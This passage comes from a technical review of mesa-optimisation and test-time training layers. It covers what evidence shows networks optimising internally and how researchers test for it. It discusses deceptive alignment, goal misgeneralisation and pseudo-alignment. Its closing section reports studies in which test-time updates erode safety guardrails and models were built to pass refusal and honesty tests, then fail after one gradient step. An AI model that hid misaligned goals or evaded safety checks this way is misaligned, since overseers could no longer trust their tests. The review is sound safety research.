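Most of these layers require training a new model, but In-Place TTT adapts an existing one. It treats the last matrix of the model's MLP blocks as fast weights and updates it after each chunk of input. The targets contain information about the following tokens, so the inner objective resembles next-token prediction.

The benefit has been hard to find on realistic tasks. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the method on questions about long chat histories, where it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 33.4% to 33.6%. They suspected that irrelevant text was crowding out the answers, and tested this using labels that showed which chunks contained the answers. Larger updates from those chunks raised accuracy to 37.8%, while larger updates from the other chunks lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%. The update rule may also contribute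 to the problem, because it adds to the weights regardless of what they already return.

Select-TTT scales each update by how relevant the chunk seems to the user's question. It estimates relevance from the probability the model gives to the question's words. This improved accuracy on two benchmarks and with two models. However, the method needs the question while the model processes the text, so an assistant that reads a document before anyone asks about it can't use this signal.

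Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, changed the outer objective but not the inner update. Next-token prediction does little to train a model to remember that someone moved a key from the pantry to the bedroom, unless the text soon mentions the key again. They trained models on simulated events, with questions about facts that had appeared at least 4,096 tokens earlier. On BABILong, a test of reasoning over long texts, a LaCT model trained this way scored 31.1%, compared with 25.6% for one trained on the events alone. DeltaNet improved from 21.2% to 22.5%, which could be chance. The comparison can't separate the effect of the delay from that of practising questions and answers, but it suggests that these memories are weak partly because of how people train them.

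### One memory for every layer

In most designs, each layer has its own memory. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Test-Time Training*, let all the layers read and write a single shared memory. An early layer can then use what a late layer wrote during the previous chunk, which separate memories don't allow.

In their best version, the shared memory consists of many small networks, and each layer chooses which to use. They compared it with a version that had the same total memory but gave each layer a private share. On RULER, a set of retrieval tests for long texts, sharing raised accuracy by 2.6 points in a model with 124 million weights and by 2.1 points in one with 760 million. The larger model still scored only 27.9%. Performance fell when they stopped layers from reading what other layers had written, so the model was using the shared content. A layer's memory in such a model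 may therefore contain information that the layer never stored.

### Use in released models

Two language models released in 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, use delta-rule layers for about three quarters of their attention layers and ordinary attention for the rest. The delta-rule layers take a gradient step on a hand-designed loss for every token they read, whether or not ordinary language models learn to do the same.

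The evidence for more elaborate inner optimisers comes from smaller research models. The TTT-Linear team trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights, and the MesaNet team trained models with up to 1 billion. AI companies rarely publish the full architecture of their closed models, so it isn't publicly known whether any of them contain a TTT layer, a Titans memory or a mesa-layer.

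## What the cases show about mesa-optimisation

A delta-rule layer takes gradient steps because engineers wrote them into its code. The worry about mesa-optimisation concerns optimisers that nobody wrote, with objectives that nobody chose, so some of the eight cases bear on it much more than others. In the table, "trained for" means that the outer loop directly rewarded the network for learning or optimising well, and "emerged" means that the outer loop scored the network on something else. Planning has two rows because engineers built the planner into one system but not the other.

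| Case | What changes as it runs | Inner objective | Origin of the objective | Origin of the update rule | Evidence of inner optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM optimiser | Another network's weights | That network's loss | Built in | Trained for | Strong |
| Networks that refine latent variables | Image estimates or codes | Likelihood or evidence lower bound | Built in, though training can add a prior | Trained for | Strong |
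| Recurrent networks with frozen weights | Hidden state | Often unknown | Trained for, if there is one | Trained for | Strong for learning, weak for any particular objective |
| Planning: Universal Planning Networks | A plan | Distance from the goal | Form built in, distance learned | Built in | Certain |
| Planning: Sokoban network | A plan | Unclear | Emerged | Emerged | Strong for planning, disputed for an objective |
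| Transformers trained on regression | Activations | Squared error on the examples | Trained for | Trained for | Strong with linear attention, mixed otherwise |
| Transformers trained on the next item | Activations | Squared error in predicting each item from the one before | Emerged | Emerged | Strong for one linear layer, moderate for deeper networks |
| Pretrained language models | Activations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
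| Layers built to optimise | Fast weights | Usually squared error in recalling values from keys | Form built in, keys and values learned | Built in | Certain |

The evidence for inner optimisation is strongest in the systems where engineers specified the most. Anyone can read a built-in update rule in the code, and a learned rule is much easier to recognise when researchers know which algorithm to compare it with. They have such an algorithm for linear regression but not for ordinary text, so the evidence for pretrained language models is weak partly because a learned optimiser would be hard to detect in them.

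### Why varied tasks favour an inner optimiser

Both the objective and the update rule emerged in only two cases, the Sokoban network and the transformers trained on artificial sequences. Both trained on problems that kept changing, with new levels in one case and new dynamics in the other. Hubinger and colleagues had described a toy model in which this kind of variety favours inner optimisers. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of options left to choose from. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs its own behaviour. It can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of optimising for itself in every situation, and divide the rest among the situations as ready-made habits. Each situation then gets

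(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Suppose that P is 100 and f(x) is x². With 4 situations, the best x is 2, which gives 26 bits, hardly more than the 25 available with no inner optimisation. With 20 situations, the best x is 10, which gives 10 bits instead of 5.

The networks trained on sequences with a single set of dynamics showed no sign of an inner optimiser, which fits the low end of this model. But a couple of matching cases barely test the model, and Hubinger and colleagues say it makes many questionable assumptions. The assumption that every situation needs its own behaviour also fails for language, since one stored fact about Germany can help with many prompts.

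The 2019 paper also suggests that limiting a network's running time discourages inner optimisers, because training then favours heuristics worked out in advance. An ordinary transformer's fixed number of layers is such a limit. A network with memory can spread an optimisation over many steps, as the Sokoban network does when it carries an unfinished plan over to its next move.

The transformer results also weaken a doubt raised in the paper, that a large part of an optimisation algorithm might have to be in place before any of it helped. A single layer of linear attention can take a useful gradient step, and each further layer can remove some of the remaining error, so training can build this particular optimiser one layer at a time. This doesn't carry over to algorithms like tree search, where generating possible moves is useless until the network can also score them.

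### Is one gradient step a search?

The 2019 definition requires a system to search through options for those that score high. A one-layer transformer given a regression prompt multiplies and adds to output a number, without evaluating alternatives. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) defines search as evaluating several candidates before returning the best one, and a single gradient step doesn't meet that definition.

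Ordinary gradient descent might also fail this test, since it usually returns its last candidate rather than its best, but Hubinger and colleagues explicitly count learning algorithms as optimisers. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) gives a more useful account. It defines selection as a process that constructs an option, gets feedback on it and tries again, where only the final result matters. Local search still qualifies, although it looks only at small changes to the latest option.

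On this account, a network needs more than one layer to count as a mesa-optimiser. In a deeper network, the second layer works on the errors the first leaves, so it responds to how well the previous attempt did, whereas a single layer has no previous attempt to respond to. This is awkward for the mesa-optimiser claim, because trained weights match gradient descent most closely in single layers.

### An objective that exists only in the arithmetic

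The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, which opened a discussion of the 2022 regression paper, quotes a harder objection from the writer nostalgebraist. The objection is that calling such a network an optimiser is vacuous unless the network could adapt to a different objective. Otherwise, any program "optimises" something, because one can always pick a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does.

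Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which a system actually uses in its search, from the behavioural objective, which an observer could infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The question is therefore whether the transformer uses the squared error internally or an observer only infers it from the transformer's behaviour.

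Consider the regression example with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1. Starting from zero, a gradient step on the squared error predicts 3. A step on the absolute error would depend only on the sign of each error, and would predict

0.1 × (1 × 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 × 3) = 0.9

A linear attention layer can't be switched from the first calculation to the second by changing a setting, because it can't compute signs. It performs gradient descent on one loss and contains no general procedure for taking gradients. By contrast, the code surrounding the 2016 LSTM optimiser could supply the gradient of any loss.

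Another participant in the discussion asked how much of a circuit can change before it counts as a new circuit rather than the old one with a new objective. For example, a prompt could switch a circuit between three different losses, or changing a single weight could do so. The commenter suspected that the question has no sharp answer, just as there is no sharp definition of "agent".

Nostalgebraist's requirement is stricter than the wording of the definition, but it matters because a search procedure that works for many objectives is more worrying than one tied to squared error. A small change to the general procedure's objective could redirect all of its ability. No one has found a general procedure like this in the Sokoban network either. When researchers edited that network's activations, they changed its plan but not its objective.

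### Trained to optimise, or only to predict

The LSTM optimiser is a case of meta-optimisation, because reducing another network's loss was its task. The regression transformers are harder to place.

Taken literally, the distinction between meta- and mesa-optimisation makes these learned optimisers mesa-optimisers, because the outer loop scored only their prediction for the query, not whether they reduced the error on the examples. But the network could do well only by learning from those examples. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* makes this point by contrasting these models with GPT-3, whose developers wanted only a next-word predictor. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues agreed that such training forces in-context learning, and classed their earlier paper as explicit meta-learning.

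Their own sequence experiments are a better test, but an imperfect one, because they chose the data to make memorising useless. The Sokoban agent is the most likely to have developed its procedure unprompted, because its reward came only from playing the game.

None of the eight cases clearly counts as mesa-optimisation under a strict definition, which requires several tries, an objective separable from the rest of the procedure, and training on some other task. The Sokoban network comes closest. Under a looser definition, which requires only repeated improvement towards an identifiable quantity, the deeper transformers trained on artificial sequences probably count too.

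### The dispute over the 2022 paper

The forum discussion was mostly about what the result meant for safety. The researcher davidad called the paper "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The person who started the discussion was less struck by this, since recurrent agents such as RL² already seemed to be mesa-optimisers. They found it more interesting that the inner process looked like gradient descent.

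Another commenter replied that the original worry depends on what a system optimises. Gaining power or deceiving people might help a network that predicts its outputs' effects on the world and grades the outputs by those effects, but it wouldn't help a network that finds the x for which (x² − 2)² is smallest. Since the transformers only fit a model to the numbers in a prompt, most of the argument about dangerous optimisers doesn't apply to them.

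A third participant answered that the 2019 definition never required an objective of that kind. If it had, ordinary gradient descent would not count as an optimiser, which would be absurd. The participant agreed that the transformers were not power-seeking agents and that the paper provided no direct evidence of such agents.

These positions are more compatible than the tone of the exchange suggests. The result counts against the claim that networks are too limited, or gradient descent too crude, to produce any inner optimiser. As one participant noted, it does not address the argument that training would favour objectives concerned only with prediction over those concerned with consequences. In the same discussion, von Oswald limited the claim of a mechanistic understanding to simple problems and to transformers made only of self-attention.

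A footnote in the 2019 paper supports the second commenter's view more than the paper's definition does. Hubinger and colleagues write that their ultimate concern is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. A proof that a network meets the definition would therefore not settle how dangerous the network is.

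### Inner search and inner control

Demski's main objection to the definition is that it leaves out control. A selection process can try an option and discard it, but a controller gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile uses feedback to correct its course, but it can't fly several routes and keep the best. A plant adjusts to its surroundings in complicated ways with no apparent target written down inside it. A chess program combines selection and control, because it has one game to win but chooses each move by searching through many possible games.

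Several of the learned systems look more like controllers than searchers. Demski treats the multi-armed bandit, the slot-machine problem used to test RL², as a control problem because every pull has real consequences. An RL² agent could play well by keeping a record of wins and losses in its hidden state and applying a fixed rule to it, so good scores don't show that it compares candidate strategies. The Sokoban network is more like the chess program, because it can abandon a bad route before pushing a box into a corner, which it couldn't undo.

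Demski suggests that a powerful inner controller might be severely misaligned, though not through an explicitly planned betrayal, and adds that nobody understands mesa-optimisers well enough to be confident about this. Failing to find a search inside a network would therefore rule out only some of the ways it could go wrong.

A simpler possibility is that the network has just learned a good model of its data. Suppose that in some climate, the longer it has rained, the more likely it is to rain tomorrow. A network that has learned this will predict rain better and better over a wet week with its weights frozen, although it contains no second learner. If the patterns become varied enough, learning a general way to adapt may be easier for the network than storing each pattern separately. The change from one to the other is probably gradual. Some forum writers use "mesa-induction" for inner learning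 that only improves predictions.

### A small case of the wrong objective

In regression prompts, the 2023 transformers kept fitting each item to the one before it, although about half of those pairs are meaningless. Fitting these false pairs is the closest thing in these cases to a measured failure of inner alignment. Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment as a match between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Their 2019 paper calls a system pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on training data but not beyond it.

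A short calculation shows how far off the inner objective is. Suppose the true rule W preserves length, there is no noise, and the numbers in the inputs are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the average squared error per number in a long prompt for three rules the network might adopt.

| Rule | Error on true pairs | Error on false pairs | Inner objective (average of both) |
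|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of W | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| W, the correct rule | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Only errors on true pairs matter for the new task. By the inner objective, however, the correct rule is no better than predicting zero every time, and the best linear rule is half of W. A more powerful inner optimiser would only come closer to this wrong rule. The trained transformers' errors followed much the same curve as those of least squares on the mixed pairs, so the calculation is a reasonable idealisation of what the transformers did.

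As in the feared case, the ability to fit a model carried over to the new task, the objective no longer suited that task, and the resulting error was systematic. Von Oswald and colleagues don't present the example as an alignment failure.

One can also attribute the failure to the network's model instead of its objective. The best policy for predicting every item in a regression prompt is to apply W after an input and predict zero after an answer, which reduces the average error to 0.5. A single linear rule can't do both. On this description, the inner objective is still next-item prediction, but the inner model is too simple for the prompt. Similarly, one could say that the agent that runs to red objects instead of doors has the wrong objective, or that it has the wrong idea of what a door is.

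The transformers lack most of the features that make mesa-optimisation frightening. Their objective concerns numbers in a prompt, so nothing that happens after the output affects it. They don't plan, and they fit a new model for every sequence, so what they learned from one prompt doesn't carry over to the next. There is also no sign that they represent their own training. Deceptive alignment, the 2019 paper's most serious scenario, depends on such a representation, because the mesa-optimiser has to model the base objective and satisfy it as a means to some other end.

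*Clarifying mesa-optimization* similarly lists things an AI would need to take over, including awareness of its situation, deception and goals that differ from people's. It names long-term planning as the component of mesa-optimisation that adds most to the danger. The Sokoban network plans dozens of moves ahead, but only to move boxes on a small grid.

### Whether the idea still helps

Recent authors still apply the 2019 framework to current models. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls mesa-optimisation a fundamental structural challenge and argues that capable systems are likely to develop it, partly because a compact search procedure can replace a huge table of answers. Safety measures designed around the base objective might then fail to cover the mesa-objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that mesa-optimisation can happen whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model,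 including one that predicts the next word. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured people with a taste for sweet food when nutrients were scarce. That taste now makes many people overweight.

*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished 2025 post, takes the opposite view. It argues that evolution could easily produce inner optimisers because optimisation needs loops, and a gene can build a neuron that fires repeatedly. An ordinary transformer uses each weight only once per forward pass. To repeat an evaluation ten times, it would have to learn ten copies of it in different layers, and gradient descent has no obvious way to coordinate them. A search procedure that is compact in a programming language is therefore not compact in a transformer, which undercuts the argument from compression.

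While writing the post, the author found research on gradient descent inside transformers and decided that it refuted the post. The author later reversed that judgement, reasoning that a simplified one-layer network trained on very particular problems proves little. That objection is fair for the one-layer result, but the later networks had up to seven layers. Gradient steps also need less coordination than the argument assumes, because each step is useful by itself. The argument excludes recurrent networks, so the Sokoban agent is not a counterexample.

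*Clarifying mesa-optimization* proposes that we stop asking whether a network is or isn't a mesa-optimiser. It compares a trained network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on habits shaped by years of searching but does hardly any search in that second. The paper predicts that networks will use similar mixtures of habits and fragments of optimisation, with no clear point at which mesa-optimisation begins, but adds that more recurrence would require rethinking this view. The mixture view fits findings in language models better than the idea of a hidden, self-contained optimiser does, though it is hard to refute because almost any mechanism could count as a mixture.

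*AI Deception* (2025) treats mesa-optimisation as part of the broader problem of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The broader problem seems the better starting point for today's models, because developers can test for a wrong goal by changing the situation and watching what the model does, and a model can have a wrong goal whether or not it runs an internal search. Mesa-optimisation still matters for predicting how a model would pursue a wrong goal, because a model that can search may find harmful strategies it never practised in training.

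Current language models can also search by writing text, which the 2019 paper did not discuss at length. When a model writes out several plans, compares them and picks one, it repeats its forward pass many times, so the objection about single-use weights doesn't apply. The standard it uses to compare the plans may come from the prompt, from training or from both.

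## Interpreting models that adapt as they run

An optimisation inside a model's activations leaves no written record, unlike plans that the model writes out and compares, so researchers have to infer it from tests. The tests, roughly from weakest to strongest, are comparing outputs, comparing how outputs respond to small input changes, reading quantities with probes, replacing a layer with a simpler one, reading the weights, changing the kind of input, and intervening on the activations.

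A network runs an algorithm if it computes the algorithm's intermediate quantities and uses them as the algorithm does. Most of these tests check only part of this definition.

### Two algorithms that agree on the training data

Suppose that a prompt contains n examples of a linear rule, y = W\*x. One gradient step from W = 0 with a learning rate of 1/n gives

W = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ = W\*C, where C = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

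Least squares also multiplies by the inverse of C, which recovers W\* exactly. The two methods therefore agree whenever C is the identity matrix. For example, if W\* = (2, 3) and the inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the targets are 5, −1, 1 and −5. C is the identity for these inputs, so the gradient step finds (2, 3).

If every training prompt looks like this, comparing outputs on such prompts can't tell the two methods apart. Comparing sensitivities doesn't help either, because the derivative of a linear model's prediction with respect to the query is W, and both methods arrive at the same W. Doubling the second number in every input makes their results differ. C becomes diag(1, 4), the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, and the targets become 8, −4, 4 and −8. Least squares still finds (2, 3), but the gradient step gives (2, 12), whose second coordinate is four times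 too large. For the query (1, 1), the gradient step therefore predicts 14 instead of 5.

Standard experiments come close to this case because they usually draw every input number independently with variance 1, so C approaches the identity as the prompt gets longer. The two methods are easier to tell apart on short prompts, where C varies by chance.

Comparing models' sensitivities reveals some differences that average loss does not, since two models can make errors of the same size while fitting different rules. The comparison is weaker for nonlinear networks. Von Oswald and colleagues noted in 2022 that the prediction and its derivative are only the first two terms of a Taylor expansion, so two models' prediction curves can match at one point but differ farther from it.

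### Why better readings in later layers don't prove iteration

The logit lens, a popular tool for studying language models, applies the model's own final readout to the activations after each layer to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens trains a separate linear readout for every layer. Its predictions become more accurate from layer to layer, as if the model were refining a guess.

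Almost any deep network that works would produce this pattern. An image classifier may detect lines first, then curves, circles, eyes and finally faces. A person is easier to recognise from faces than from lines, so probes trained separately on each layer would improve with depth even if the early layers contained no provisional answer. The next-item probes of 2023 have the same weakness, because von Oswald and colleagues trained a new one for every layer and context length.

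A stricter test would fit one readout and use it unchanged on every layer. The readout would work throughout only if the network kept its prediction in a consistent format as successive layers changed it. Results from the tuned lens partly support the idea of a consistent format in language models. A lens trained on one layer loses only a little accuracy on others, though the loss tends to grow with the distance between the layers.

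Residual connections are another possible explanation. They pass on most of the information unchanged, so an old readout keeps working. Even a perfect result on the stricter test would show only that a provisional answer improves, not which rule improves it.

### Simplified stand-ins

The 2023 sequence experiments tested linear replacements for softmax layers only on familiar kinds of sequence. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested simplified versions of transformers on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The original transformers had two layers and had learned to match brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep.

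The full networks handled new bracket structures almost perfectly. The researchers then reduced the keys and queries in the second layer to four dimensions, chosen using training data. The simplified networks made nearly all the same predictions as the originals on familiar structures, but their predictions differed considerably on new ones. Someone who studied only the simplified version would conclude that the network generalised worse than it did.

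Another stand-in, which replaced the softmax with attention to the single best match, erred in the opposite direction. It was faithful to the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it slightly exceeded the original's accuracy of about 75%. The team found similar gaps in larger models that predicted the next character of Java code, when tested on deeper nesting or other programming languages. They suggest that the gaps may be larger on tasks that need a precise rule, and an inner optimiser would be such a rule.

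*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives one reason for such errors. In a network that had learned an easy and a hard feature of its input, keeping only the two main directions of variation preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. A simplification can therefore preserve most of the variation and still lose an important calculation.

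### Reading the weights

The weights of a single linear layer determine what it computes for every possible input, so examining them can answer questions that examining outputs can't. But different weights can compute the same function. In linear attention, the output depends on the weights only through two matrix products, one from the value and output matrices and the other from the key and query matrices. Doubling one product and halving the other leaves the output unchanged.

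When a trained layer's weights don't match those of a hand-built one, the network may be running a different algorithm, or the same one in a different form. Researchers have to correct for differences in form before they compare the two layers, and a simple rescaling wasn't enough for the five-layer regression network.

### Changing the inputs

A new input distribution can distinguish between candidate algorithms only if they respond to it differently. In the example above, changing C separates the two methods, but using larger targets or a different query wouldn't.

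As with the attacks on regression transformers, the exact error is more informative than the failure itself. A gradient step at the same rate makes the second coordinate exactly four times too large, and another method would be unlikely to produce the same error.

More varied training doesn't always remove the failure. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that one layer of linear attention still performs poorly on new prompts when C varies between training prompts. This happens because the layer multiplies by a single fixed matrix. The identity is correct for the first set of inputs above and diag(1, 1/4) is correct for the second, but no matrix is correct for both. Larger nonlinear transformers were more robust in the paper's experiments.

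*Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) likewise improved transformers' performance on unfamiliar inputs by drawing a random variance between 0 and 2 for each input number in every training sequence. But training on different data produces a different network, so the new network's success doesn't show which algorithm the original ran.

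Badly scaled inputs can separate fast methods from slow ones. Suppose C is diag(1, 100). A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 removes all the error in the second direction but leaves 99% of it in the first. Ten more gradient steps leave about 90%. Newton's method squares the remaining fraction at each step, so ten steps starting from 99% leave about 0.003%.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that transformers can learn from badly scaled examples too. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. This is strong evidence that those networks don't use plain gradient descent, but weaker evidence that they use Newton's method. The paper's hand-built version of Newton's method needs roughly one layer per iteration, so the trained layers can't be following that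 construction exactly.

### Intervening in the right place

Unlike a probe, an intervention changes a quantity and checks whether later layers respond as the algorithm predicts, so the choice of quantity matters.

In the regression network with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction after the first layer is 3 and the errors stored with the examples are 1 and 2. The second layer adds 1.5 to the prediction. If a researcher lowers the prediction to 2 between the layers, expecting the next gradient step to make up some of the difference, the second layer still adds 1.5, because it uses only the stored errors. This would look like evidence that the network doesn't perform gradient descent, although it was built to. A better test is to halve the stored errors to 0.5 and 1. The second layer then adds 0.75, as a gradient step should.

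A successful intervention is evidence only about the quantity that the researchers changed. Editing the Sokoban network's plan showed that the network follows it, but tracing how routes grow required separate analysis of the weights. A large edit can also put the activations into a state that the network would never reach by itself, so experiments need random edits of similar size for comparison.

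### One set of weights, many functions

Even if these tests identify exactly which learning rule a network runs, researchers still can't predict what it will do without knowing the examples in its input. The first layer of the regression network multiplies its query by 1 after the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), but by −1 after (1, −2) and (2, −4). Other targets can make it multiply by any number, and the trained weights are the same each time.

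Someone auditing those weights could correctly conclude that the layer takes one gradient step at a rate of 0.1. That would fully describe the learning rule, but not everything the rule might learn. The auditor could still identify some useful limits, for example that the layer can learn only linear functions and that it starts again with every prompt.

Testing depends heavily on how long a change lasts. If the fast weights reset between sequences, as in the shared-memory models of Cai and colleagues, the model is still a fixed function from whole sequences to outputs. Ordinary tests therefore apply, although they can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible long inputs. If changes carry over from one user or task to the next, the model in use gradually diverges from the one people tested.

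### Whether a written objective makes a layer clearer

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues suggested that replacing a chain of layers with a single mesa-layer could make a network more interpretable and more efficient. The suggestion has some merit, because anyone can measure how well the layer's stored model fits its keys and values. But training determines what those keys and values represent, as it does in TTT layers, so the formula doesn't show what the layer is learning about a text.

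The outer loop scores the network's final predictions, so a layer may also be useful for reasons other than doing well on its stated objective. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) gave trained test-time training models extra inner steps. The inner loss usually fell, but the models' final results got worse. The researchers then retrained models from scratch with gradient ascent in the inner loop, so that every update increased the inner loss. A LaCT language model trained this way had a perplexity of 16.19, compared with 16.43 for the ordinary version. Replacing the queries with keys gave 16.18.

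They conclude that these layers don't store and retrieve key-value pairs, and show that the updates can be rewritten as a form of linear attention. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. LaCT's inner loss is −v · f(k), which contains no prediction error. Suppose a linear memory starts at zero and is given the value 3 to store under the key 1. Gradient descent on this loss stores 3 and gradient ascent stores −3, but if training reverses the sign of the readout in the ascent version, both return 3. In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) proves a more general form of this symmetry and points out that equal performance after retraining can't establish that a memory is absent.

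Liu and colleagues themselves give a simple explanation for the result with extra steps. The rest of the network was trained with a particular number of inner steps, so changing that number creates a mismatch. Their algebra also doesn't rule out error correction. If the inner loss is a squared error, the "value" in the rewritten formula is a multiple of the prediction error, so the formula still includes the correction.

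These experiments are nevertheless a good reason not to infer a layer's function from its stated loss. Liu and colleagues also simplified LaCT step by step until only linear attention remained, and perplexity rose only to 16.80. Updating just the last layer of the memory lowered perplexity to 15.93, so much of the inner optimiser was evidently unnecessary in that model.

### Looking inside trained fast weights

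Hu examined released TTT models, which do use a squared error. These models normalise the memory's prediction before comparing it with the target. Normalisation discards the prediction's overall size, so the gradient can't include a part that only makes the prediction larger or smaller. At the settings where training starts, the term that should subtract the old prediction is almost entirely of this kind, so it nearly vanishes even though the loss is a squared error.

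The term reappears when training changes the normalisation settings. In three trained models, its average size was between 25% and 32% of the whole gradient's. To test how much the term matters, Hu changed the updates in two of the models without retraining them. The table gives perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

| Change to the fast-weight updates | 760 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
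|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Old prediction not subtracted | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| The same, with each gradient's size restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| Direction reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |
| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |

The models depend heavily on their fast weights, since perplexity more than quadruples without updates. Subtracting the old prediction matters much less, at least for this novel. Without the subtraction, the update still depends on the current prediction through the normalisation, so the memory does not become purely additive.

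Reversing the direction severely harms performance here because the rest of the network can't adjust. By contrast, when Hu trained a small classifier from scratch with a squared-error memory, it still reached 70.4% accuracy with ascent, compared with 79.5% with descent. The language model test also used only one book, which may have been in the training data. It didn't measure whether the models can replace an outdated fact, which subtracting the old prediction should let them do.

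### Safety after an update

Few studies inspect the fast weights of trained language models in this way, and few test whether safety training survives updates made while a model is in use. The safety studies mostly examine changes to a model's ordinary weights.

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) measured the share of harmful requests that received at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. Adapting models to the user's prompt alone raised this share from 4% to 17% on average, though it barely affected the larger models.

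In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) studied a method that rewards a model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agree on. Practice on maths problems mostly left the models about as harmful as before. With a mixture of prompts, the updates tended to strengthen whichever behaviour was already dominant, refusing or complying, and the models improved less at maths. One would expect this from a reward for agreement, since it doesn't depend on whether the common answer is right or safe.

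Testing a model before an update can't rule out such changes. For example, a network that computes w₂w₁x gives the same outputs when both weights are 1 as when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. After one gradient step on half the squared error, with an input of 1, a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first version's output for that input rises from 1 to 1.02, and the second's rises from 1 to 2.00. This difference could have been predicted from the weights, but not from the earlier outputs.

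In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) use the same freedom to prove that even unlimited testing of a fixed model's outputs can't certify that it will behave well after a single gradient step on harmless data. They also built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, refusals and honesty, then failed them after one such step. They trained these models to have the flaw, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces it.

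Fast weights that reset are somewhat easier to test, because any test on a long input includes their updates. But none of these safety studies checks whether a model with TTT layers keeps refusing harmful requests as its fast weights change over a long text.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released model keep learning is that it loses its certification, rather than the computing time required. Benchmark reports, red-team reviews and external sign-offs all refer to one fixed set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to update its weights without changing the released file. But the updates are meant to change the model's answers, so a review of its earlier behaviour can become outdated even if the file is identical.
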